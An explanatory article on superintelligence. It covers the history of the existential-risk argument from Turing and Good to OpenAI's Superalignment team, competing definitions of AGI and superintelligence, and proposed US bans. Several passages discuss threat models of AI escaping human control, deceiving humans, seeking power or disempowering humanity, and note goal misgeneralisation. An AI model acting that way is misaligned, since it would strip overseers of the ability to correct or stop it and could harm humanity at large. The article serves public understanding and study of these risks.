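# Superintelligence, the argument that it could pose an existential risk, and OpenAI's case for Superalignment

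## Background: the idea of a machine smarter than people

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about such machines since the middle of the twentieth century, often warning that people might not be able to control something that thinks better than they do. Some researchers now consider that loss of control a threat to human survival, while others find the arguments weak. In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it had no solution for controlling a superintelligence and set up a team called Superalignment to look for one.

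### How a model comes by its behaviour

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A language model works on text in small pieces. It computes a probability for every possible next piece based on the pieces so far, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The result of each computation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit in a network affects the units in the next layer. A large model has billions of weights, which are set during training rather than entered by hand.

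The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment written for governments by more than 100 experts, describes the training process. First, in pre-training, developers feed the model an immense quantity of text, images or audio. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the output would have been a little better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and gives the model a broad base of information and a grasp of context. Post-training then turns the model into a usable product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers can base the reward on a program that checks the answer or runs the code, instead of on people's opinions.

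Programmers do not write a model's behaviour directly. They can write down principles and train the model on them, but the principles take effect only through the changes that training makes to the weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, borrows a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah and says such systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares them with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another or why it made a mistake.

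Researchers do understand some of what happens inside a model. At Anthropic, they found more than 30 million internal patterns in one medium-sized model that matched concepts a person could recognise, among them "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei suspects that even a small model may hold a billion or more. In another exercise, one group at the company planted a flaw in a model and asked other groups to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of tools for looking inside the model. That is encouraging, but those groups knew there was a flaw to find. For most purposes, developers still learn how a model behaves by testing it, which covers only the situations somebody thought to test.

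An AI agent acts more directly on the world than a model that only answers questions, which affects it through the people who read the answers. Developers build an agent by connecting a model to tools such as a web browser, a file system and a memory, and adding code that runs the model in a loop. The model plans a step, takes it, receives the result and plans the next. A user can give the agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent may carry out a long series of actions towards it with little or no human oversight. Much of the argument about superintelligence concerns agents, because a system that pursues goals over many steps has more opportunity to do something nobody asked for.

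### Alignment, control and existential risk

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The definition leaves open whose intentions count. A system could harm everybody else by doing exactly what its user wants, or it could refuse its owner's request because it conflicts with a widely shared moral standard. This section uses a narrower sense, in which an aligned system tries to do what the people directing it intend.

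Training can miss that target in at least two ways. In goal misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. If they reward answers that human judges like, they may get answers that sound convincing whether or not they are true. In goal misgeneralisation, which is harder to notice, the reward can be right but the system still learns a different goal that happened to fit the training examples. For example, if developers train a program to find the exit of a maze, and the exit is on the right in every training maze, the program may learn to go right instead. It will then score perfectly in training, and the error will appear only in a maze with the exit on the left.

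Control is separate from alignment. It means being able to adjust or halt a system's behaviour, even when that behaviour is unwanted. A badly aligned system under firm control may be merely useless, but if people cannot stop it, the outcome depends on its goals.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The harm must be permanent, so a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A world in which everyone survived but humanity permanently lost the ability to decide its own future might well be one. Writers on AI call this loss disempowerment and often mention it together with extinction, although the two outcomes are quite different.

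### From Turing to OpenAI's announcement

The worry about machines smarter than people predates modern AI. In a 1951 talk in Manchester, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He was alluding to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had imagined machines evolving until they ruled their makers.

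*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) also mentions Butler, and turns the fear into something closer to an engineering argument. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers have not put in. His evidence was a checkers program that gave numerical weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, compared its past games with their results, and changed the weights to favour whatever had gone with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Modern training also adjusts numerical weights according to results, but on a vastly larger scale.

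Wiener drew two dangers from the example. The first was that a machine may act so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. The second was that people may give a machine the wrong goal. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may be bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener therefore argued that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to make sure beforehand that its goal is the one they "really desire". Neither danger requires a machine more intelligent than a person, and Wiener expected the brain to keep some advantage for a long time.

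The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, which made "singularity" a common name for this sort of runaway change, quotes the passage. In it, Good says the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The abstract of Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Good also thought it more probable than not that one would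 exist before the end of the twentieth century.

For decades this remained a minority interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did the most to change that. According to the publisher's description, the question is whether people, who get to make the first move, could set the starting conditions so that an intelligence explosion would be survivable. In a review titled *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage called the book a seminal contribution and noted enthusiastic recommendations from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Brundage also complained that mischaracterizations of Bostrom's ideas and the endorsers' beliefs were everywhere.

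By 2023, people building the technology were among those expressing concern. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many people shared them. The signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* begin with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. They also include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

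The statement succeeded on that point, and it is good evidence that the concern was not confined to outsiders. It is much weaker evidence about the risk itself. The sentence gives no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen, and it does not mention superintelligence. People could sign it whether they thought the chance was one in two or one in a thousand.

Five weeks later, OpenAI published *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). In it, Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, went further than the statement by naming a specific technical problem, how to make systems much smarter than humans follow human intent, and writing that OpenAI could not yet solve it.

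### Where AI stands in December 2026

When OpenAI made that announcement, it conceded that superintelligence seemed far off. It now seems less distant. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force, which settled a famous open problem. In the second half of November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists the release among several AI developments of a single week. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a striking practical result, an AI-run translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Abilities remain uneven, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged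 OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. Industry leaders have nonetheless begun to describe superintelligence as near or already arriving. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that it "is arriving" (*'Superintelligence is arriving'*, The News International, 2026), and Altman said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026).

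### Three separate questions

Remarks like these tend to conflate three questions that have to be answered separately: what "superintelligence" means, whether such a system would be dangerous, and whether anyone knows how to control it.

Genewein and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, use "superintelligence" to mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. That is a far higher standard than outperforming the best individual expert. Some experts told Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that superintelligence may come next year, but a reader needs to know which standard the speaker means to interpret such a forecast. The Riemann proof shows how far machines have come in mathematics, but by itself it is very little evidence about whether a more general system would harm anyone.

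Informed people disagree widely about how dangerous superintelligence would be. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, states that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods is human extinction. Amodei observed that some people find the theoretical arguments for deceitful, power-seeking AI compelling while others find them laughable, and said he sympathised with both reactions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as acting autonomously. That finding leaves open what a much more capable system would be inclined to do, and the case for existential risk depends on inclination as well as ability.

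Whether people could control a superintelligence depends on the state of alignment research. Someone may believe that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and still not worry about building one, because they expect engineers to have learned to align it by then. They may point out that engineers handle other lethal technologies every day. Someone else may doubt that such a system would turn against people and still object to switching it on without a tested way to switch it off. In 2023, OpenAI held that the danger was real, that no adequate method of control existed, and that a concentrated research effort could probably find one within four years.

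## What superintelligence means and how it differs from AGI

By nearly every definition, a superintelligence is a system that thinks much better than people do. The definitions differ over how many kinds of thinking it must be good at, how large its lead must be, and which people it must beat. For example, if a company built a system that was as good as the best specialists in every profession but no better than them in any, some common definitions would count it as a superintelligence and others would not.

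Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches a person across most cognitive tasks. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), "superintelligence" generally refers to theoretical AI that would surpass even AGI. This definition doesn't specify how far an AI must surpass AGI to count as superintelligence, and people also disagree about where AGI begins.

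### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

I. J. Good's 1965 paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition is very demanding, because a machine that beat every mathematician, engineer and novelist would still fail to meet it if the best human diplomats negotiated slightly better than it did. Good compared the machine only with individuals, not with large groups of people working together.

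Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities, but his argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. A system that was bad at diplomacy, for example, could set off the explosion before it met Good's definition. In 2026 US legislators drafted a ban that accounts for this possibility. It would cover any system that could greatly speed up AI research, regardless of its other abilities.

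Nick Bostrom has given two definitions of superintelligence. His 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Later writing on existential risk mostly uses the 2014 wording or something close to it.

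Both versions allow a few gaps in ability, which Good's does not. But the book replaces "the best human brains" with "humans", which could set a much lower standard. The average adult cannot read an X-ray or draft a patent, so a competent radiologist or patent lawyer greatly exceeds the average adult in that field. If "humans" means typical humans, a system with ordinary professional skill in every field would meet the book's definition. Bostrom almost certainly meant something stronger, but his wording allows this reading.

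Narrow systems do not count as superintelligent, however good they are. Bostrom's example is Deep Fritz, a program that was superb at chess and could do nothing else. The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of, so an enhanced human brain, or a detailed computer simulation of one, could also be a superintelligence. "Artificial superintelligence" (ASI) strictly refers only to the machine version, although in current debate people use it interchangeably with "superintelligence".

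### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagined a simulated brain running at 10,000 times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would still move at its normal pace, so waiting one minute for a colleague's answer would feel like a week, and bacteria in an experiment would grow no faster. Bostrom therefore expected such a mind to prefer working with digital objects.

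A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Firms, scientific fields and countries are weaker collective intelligences. Collectives do best on work that their members can split into parts, pursue in parallel and check separately, such as designing a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. They do less well on problems that a single mind has to consider as a whole. Because the definition refers to *current* systems, the standard changes over time. Bostrom remarked that by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people lived in small bands, humanity today might already come close to collective superintelligence.

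A quality superintelligence would be at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a way that more speed or more minds could not produce. Bostrom explained the idea by comparing people with chimpanzees, which lack certain human capacities, above all complex language, and would still lack them if they thought faster or were a thousand times as numerous. A quality superintelligence might likewise have capacities that people lack. Bostrom conceded that the notion is murky, since nobody has any experience of intelligence above the human range.

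How far superintelligence is from AGI depends on which of these forms it takes. Genewein and colleagues point out that, unlike a brain, an AI can think faster or along more lines at once when given more computing power, and that its owners can copy it along with everything it has learned. An AI that was only as good as a person might therefore become a speed superintelligence, or part of a collective one, once its owners had enough chips. The copies would have to work together well, which is an open problem, and extra computing power might bring diminishing returns. Still, neither route obviously needs a new discovery about intelligence, whereas quality superintelligence might need several.

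### Where AGI begins and how far above it superintelligence lies

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage that economists could in principle measure it, but it sometimes gives odd results. Comforting a friend takes intelligence, for example, but seldom earns money. It is also unclear whether an AGI would need a robot body, since some paid work, such as bricklaying, is largely physical.

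OpenAI has not kept to that wording either. Its February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and Beyond* described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which sounds like a step towards superintelligence. The Information reported in 2024 that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profit is a much better measure of a business's success than of what its systems can do.

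*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tried to replace the single threshold with a scale. It sorts systems by how general they are and how well they perform. A narrow system handles a clearly bounded task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The scale compares a system's performance with that of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. It has five levels, plus a lower one for things that are not AI, such as a pocket calculator. The examples are the paper's own and reflect the state of AI in 2023.

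| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
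| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None; this would be ASI |

A system can be rated as general without being equally good at everything. A Competent AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled person on most tasks and may be at expert or superhuman level on others. Morris and colleagues suggested that an ASI, the highest level, might also do things no person can do, such as decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals.

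With this scale, if one person rates a model Competent and another rates it only Emerging, both know which tests would settle the disagreement. But the scale is too coarse at the top. Its highest level is simply "better than everyone", so a system that edged past the best human in every field would get the same rating as one a million times more capable. Bostrom's requirement that a superintelligence "greatly" exceed humans would exclude the first system, and most fears about superintelligence concern something more like the second.

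Genewein and colleagues adopt part of this scheme but set a higher top level. By AGI they mean a system roughly as intelligent as a single human, with median human ability on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with Competent AGI, but *Levels of AGI* sets a considerably higher bar for specialised work because it compares systems with the median person who has the relevant skill. For drafting a contract, that person is a working lawyer, whereas the median person in the general population cannot do it. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start, because current models already are. A period in which machines are simply level with people is therefore unlikely.

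ASI, in their usage, outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. They chose this high bar partly for convenience. A single ASI might consist of millions of copies acting in parallel, as today's language models do, and comparing it with a group avoids having to decide whether it is one mind or many. They also considered a bar that is probably higher, under which a system is an ASI once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They decided against it partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, when people would still have to use the system to get anything they found worthwhile.

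Definitions that refer to human performance also have the problem that people with better tools can do more, so the standard rises as technology improves. Genewein and colleagues point out the absurd result that, if the tools may include AI, people could always match an ASI by building one and asking it for the answer. The comparison makes sense only if the tools are fixed too, so they place AGI at the level of today's humans and give the experts who compete with ASI only the technology of 2010. They add that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, since physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence.

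OpenAI used "superintelligence" more loosely in 2023. That May, its leaders described it in *Governance of Superintelligence* as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI. The company gave no threshold in its Superalignment announcement in July, but explained in footnote A that it wrote about superintelligence instead of AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". It was unsure how fast the technology would develop, so it preferred to aim at the harder problem. Controlling an AI that does office work as well as a person would therefore not show that OpenAI had solved that problem.

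### Definitions written for politics and law

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is similar in scope to Good's definition. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. A draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026), which would halt the construction of AI data centres, quotes that demand and names Hinton and Bengio among the people making it. The statement's definition leaves unclear whether "all humans" means each human separately or everyone together, though some vagueness is acceptable in a public appeal.

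Laws need more precise definitions, and American bills define superintelligence in quite different ways. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill, a government programme would assess advanced AI systems. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, special attention would go to projects moving towards superintelligence, defined as systems that can work for long periods without supervision, think at least as well as people in most fields, and perhaps alter themselves to escape human control. The performance requirement is modest, since a system only has to match people, but it must also be able to act independently.

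The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the ban covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

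Earlier that month, the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had described the first test differently. Their summary of the planned bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. A system that only matches people is what Genewein and colleagues call AGI, so under the summary's wording the law would treat systems as superintelligent at about the point where researchers start calling them general.

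The bill also covers systems that are not superintelligent under either test. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

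This is a sensible list of warning signs, and the item on AI research describes the mechanism that worried Good, but the list is far too broad as a description of superintelligence. Reason points out that the sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the ban would cover systems already in use. The evaluator METR had estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's use in research. Lawyers could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. The item on deception leaves less room for dispute, because a model that bluffs in a card game deceives humans in the ordinary sense of the word.

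A separate part of the bill would temporarily pause work on "advanced" AI. Stan reports that the sponsors' summary defines "advanced" by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. This threshold is much easier to check than whether a system exceeds human cognition, because a developer can count operations before anyone tests the model. But it is a poor guide to ability, since better training methods produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

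Politicians also use the word with no threshold in mind. In September 2026, President Donald Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reported. So when he says that whoever wins superintelligence wins, he may only mean that the United States should stay ahead in AI. Sen. Bernie Sanders, by contrast, treats loss of control as part of the idea. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his office, describes the aim as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control". But the bill's test of cognitive performance, at least, does not depend on whether people could control the machine.

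### The definitions compared

Side by side, the definitions disagree most about the comparison group.

| Definition | Breadth | Margin over humans | Compared with | Goals or autonomy required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine (1965) | All intellectual activities | Far better | The cleverest person | No |
| Bostrom, superintelligence (2014) | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better | "Humans", not further specified | No |
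| OpenAI's charter, AGI (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better | "Humans", not further specified | High autonomy |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI (2023) | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | None | The median skilled adult | No |
| Morris and colleagues, ASI (2023) | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | Every individual | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better | "All humans" | No |
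| S. 2938, as LegisLetter summarises it (2025) | Most domains | None | Human cognition | Autonomy, and potentially self-modification |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI (2026) | Most cognitive tasks | None | The median person | No |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI (2026) | Virtually all tasks and domains | Clearly better | Large groups of experts | No |
| Ban Act, performance test, as Stan reports it (2026) | Most domains or tasks | Any | Human performance | No |
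| Ban Act, danger test, as Stan reports it (2026) | Whatever disempowering humanity takes | Not stated | None | Ability to plan and act, but no particular goal |

The column on breadth is less exact than it looks, because "most" and "virtually all" presuppose a list of domains and there is no agreed list. A system that excels at mathematics could be credited with one domain, or with fifty if the list divides mathematics into fifty specialities while leaving "getting on with colleagues" whole. Formal measures of intelligence try to avoid this problem by averaging over every task a computer could in principle pose, but no one can run such a test. The choice of list matters because AI abilities are so uneven. A model may prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century and still manage a long, messy office project worse than a junior employee, so whether it exceeds people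 "in most domains" depends on the list used.

### Why consciousness and malice are missing

None of these definitions requires a superintelligence to be conscious. Bostrom left the question open in the 1998 essay and again in the book because he was mainly interested in what would lead to superintelligence and what would follow from it. A person playing chess against a modern engine will lose whether or not the engine has experiences. Morris and colleagues reviewed earlier ideas of AGI, including the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a computer that literally has a mind. They preferred to define AGI by what a system can do because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. If a future system were conscious, that would matter greatly for how people ought to treat it, but it would not make the system better at engineering or persuasion.

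The definitions leave out malice because they measure ability. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which a person can use to cure a disease or rob a bank. Good likewise treated docility as a separate condition that the machine might not meet. Even the danger test in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act concerns what a system could do, so an obedient system would count as dangerous if it could disempower humanity on somebody's orders. Requiring hostility would also make superintelligence dangerous by definition, which would be no evidence about the machines that companies are trying to build.

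Definitions differ on whether autonomy is required. The definitions in OpenAI's charter and the 2025 Senate bill require it, while *Levels of AGI* puts it on a separate scale that runs from tool to fully independent agent. Bostrom's definition covers both agents and "oracles", which only answer questions. Anyone making a claim about what a superintelligence would do therefore needs to specify which kind they mean.

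### Four hard cases

AlphaGo and AlphaFold, both from Google DeepMind, are the easiest to classify. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and Morris and colleagues rated it above the world's top scientists at that task. Good, Bostrom, and Genewein and colleagues would all deny that either is a superintelligence, because each does only one kind of thing. But the danger test in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does not mention generality, so a system that was brilliant at designing pathogens and useless at everything else might fall under it. AlphaFold is far from such a system, but a prosecutor could argue that a sufficiently good tool for predicting proteins gives "uplift" to somebody designing a biological weapon, and so has a precursor trait.

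A human mind running a thousand times faster than normal would get through a forty-year career in about two weeks. Bostrom counts such a mind as a speed superintelligence, and it would be formidable at any task with a deadline. Without a deadline, its speed would matter less. If the mind had only average ability, a thousand years of thought might still not produce the theory of relativity, so it would not "far surpass" Einstein at physics, as Good requires. Morris and colleagues don't measure speed separately, so its rating on their scale would depend on whether the examiners set a time limit. It would also fall short of ASI as Genewein and colleagues use the term. It would do a thousand years of thinking in one year, but the groups they have in mind contain tens of thousands of experts and would do at least ten times as much.

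Bostrom argued in 1998 that companies are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with one, for example. Some people think otherwise because a large corporation can do things no individual can, such as design an airliner, and they conclude that society has already learned to live with superintelligence. The definition of collective superintelligence in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also excludes today's corporations, because it requires a system to vastly outstrip every *current* cognitive system, including them. Genewein and colleagues treat a corporation as roughly what an ASI has to beat. People therefore have some experience of living alongside entities more capable than any one of them, but all of those entities have included human beings, who can refuse orders, leak documents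 or resign. A corporation consisting entirely of AI copies would have no such people, and it could count as a single ASI as Genewein and colleagues use the term.

The definitions differ most on how to classify a system that matches experts in every field but exceeds them in none. No human has ever had that range, since nobody is a leading surgeon, physicist and poet all at once. Yet Good's definition excludes such a system because some person is as good in each field, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* also excludes it. Morris and colleagues would call it an Expert or Virtuoso AGI, depending on how good the experts were. It would probably be illegal under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because it would exceed ordinary human performance in most domains. Genewein and colleagues are undecided, writing that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their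 AGI and their ASI.

The last answer seems the most reasonable, because the system would not stay in this position for long. Its owners could run thousands of copies and assign each to a different part of a problem, and no single expert could keep up with them. The copies' lead over groups of experts would depend on how well the copies worked together and how much of the work was thinking.

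## What it would mean to be smarter than all humans combined

Journalists sometimes describe superintelligence as AI that is smarter than all of humanity combined. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune article about safety researchers leaving the company, described the Superalignment team's subject as systems "more capable than the collective intelligence of all humans combined". OpenAI's announcement of the team used the weaker phrase "much smarter than us". A system could be much smarter than any one person and still do worse than a few thousand people working together, so readers who attribute Fortune's wording to OpenAI will think the company set itself a more extreme problem than it did.

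### Three readings of the phrase

"Smarter than all humans combined" can mean that a system outperforms every individual at each task (the individual reading), outperforms the best group people could organise (the group reading), or does more total cognitive work than humanity (the total-work reading).

A small example shows how these differ. Suppose humanity were one village, with 100 people who can read and one who can also break codes. The village has to solve a crime, and the evidence is 6,000 pages of letters and a coded message.

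| | The village | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | 100 readers and a codebreaker | One fast machine | 1,000 copies of a slower machine |
| Reading speed | 60 pages an hour each, 6,000 together | 120 pages an hour | 60 pages an hour each, 60,000 together |
| Time to break the cipher | One hour | Half an hour | Never |
| Time to solve the crime | One hour | About 50 hours | Never |

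Machine A beats every villager at both tasks, so it passes the individual reading. But the village solves the crime about fifty times faster and gets through far more pages, so Machine A fails the group and total-work readings. Machine B gets through ten times as many pages as the whole village, so it passes the total-work reading, at least if we measure work in pages. It fails the individual reading because the codebreaker can do something it can't, and it fails the group reading because it never solves the crime.

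However, this comparison depends on the choice to measure work in pages. If breaking the cipher counted for as much as reading 100,000 pages, the village would have done more work in that hour than Machine B. The total-work interpretation requires a common measure for different kinds of thinking, which nobody has.

This is also the reading that companies could satisfy without making AI any smarter. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. By their estimate, chips deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, companies spend 2.5 times as much on chips, and better algorithms need only a third as much computation for the same result. Together these multiply to 11.25, which they round down. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply the total by 10 billion, so for every copy of a model that can run today, there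 could be more copies than there are people. The trend may not last that long, and more advanced models may need much more computation per copy. Even if it does last, 10 billion copies of a model may still be unable to solve a problem that one copy cannot, such as breaking a cipher.

### Outperforming a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete version of the group reading. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. They compare this group to an entire specialised research field. The ASI must also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more. With 20,000 experts, it would have to beat the result of 200,000 person-years of work within about a year.

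A bar set by twenty thousand people is closer to "all humans combined" than their small share of humanity suggests, because extra people help only as long as there is separate work for them to do, and on some tasks they get in the way. Genewein and colleagues therefore define the human side of the comparison as the best that people recruited from the whole world could achieve, whether through one individual or a group of the ideal size. If the best poem would come from a single poet, the system has to write a better poem than that poet, not just a better one than a committee.

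The 2010 date keeps the human standard fixed. Without it, people with good enough tools could build an ASI and let it do the task. Genewein and colleagues argue that experts starting with 2010 technology could not do this in ten years. What happened in that decade supports their argument. AI researchers and chipmakers started with the technology of 2010 and by 2020 had produced GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs but often got simple arithmetic wrong.

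Because the test limits the experts to technology from 2010, passing it in 2035 wouldn't show that a system could outdo the real experts of that year, who will have AI of their own. Nobody can actually run the test either, since it would require 20,000 experts with no knowledge of anything invented since 2010, so researchers can only estimate what such a group would have achieved.

Genewein and colleagues also propose a "human obsolescence" test, which a system passes when adding a large group of people would no longer improve its results. Because examiners check only this, the test needs no fixed date. Suppose 20,000 experts can solve 60 of 100 research problems, while a machine solves 90 in a tenth of the time. The machine clears the expert-group bar on those problems. But if the experts and the machine together solve 97, it fails the obsolescence test, because people still contribute seven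 solutions. The obsolescence bar could be much higher than the expert-group bar if people keep finding ways to extend their own abilities with AI.

### A formula for intelligence

All these tests depend on which tasks the examiners include. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the co-authors of Genewein and colleagues' paper, published a measure that includes every task a computer could pose. An agent's score is

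Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

π is the agent, defined as any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. It could describe a person, a program or a thermostat. μ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a maze, which receives the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward. V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Σ means adding up the results for all of the infinitely many computable environments.

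We multiply each result by a weight, 2^(−K(μ)), before adding them up. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that can generate it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 11 bits gets half that. The weights have to shrink in some way like this because the total could be infinite if infinitely many environments had equal weight.

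Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one of 2 bits and a complex one of 4 bits, with weights of 1/4 and 1/16. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0.4 in the complex one scores 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.225. An agent that earns 0.6 in the simple environment and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one scores 0.15 + 0.0625 = 0.2125. The first agent counts as more intelligent, although the second did far better in the complex environment.

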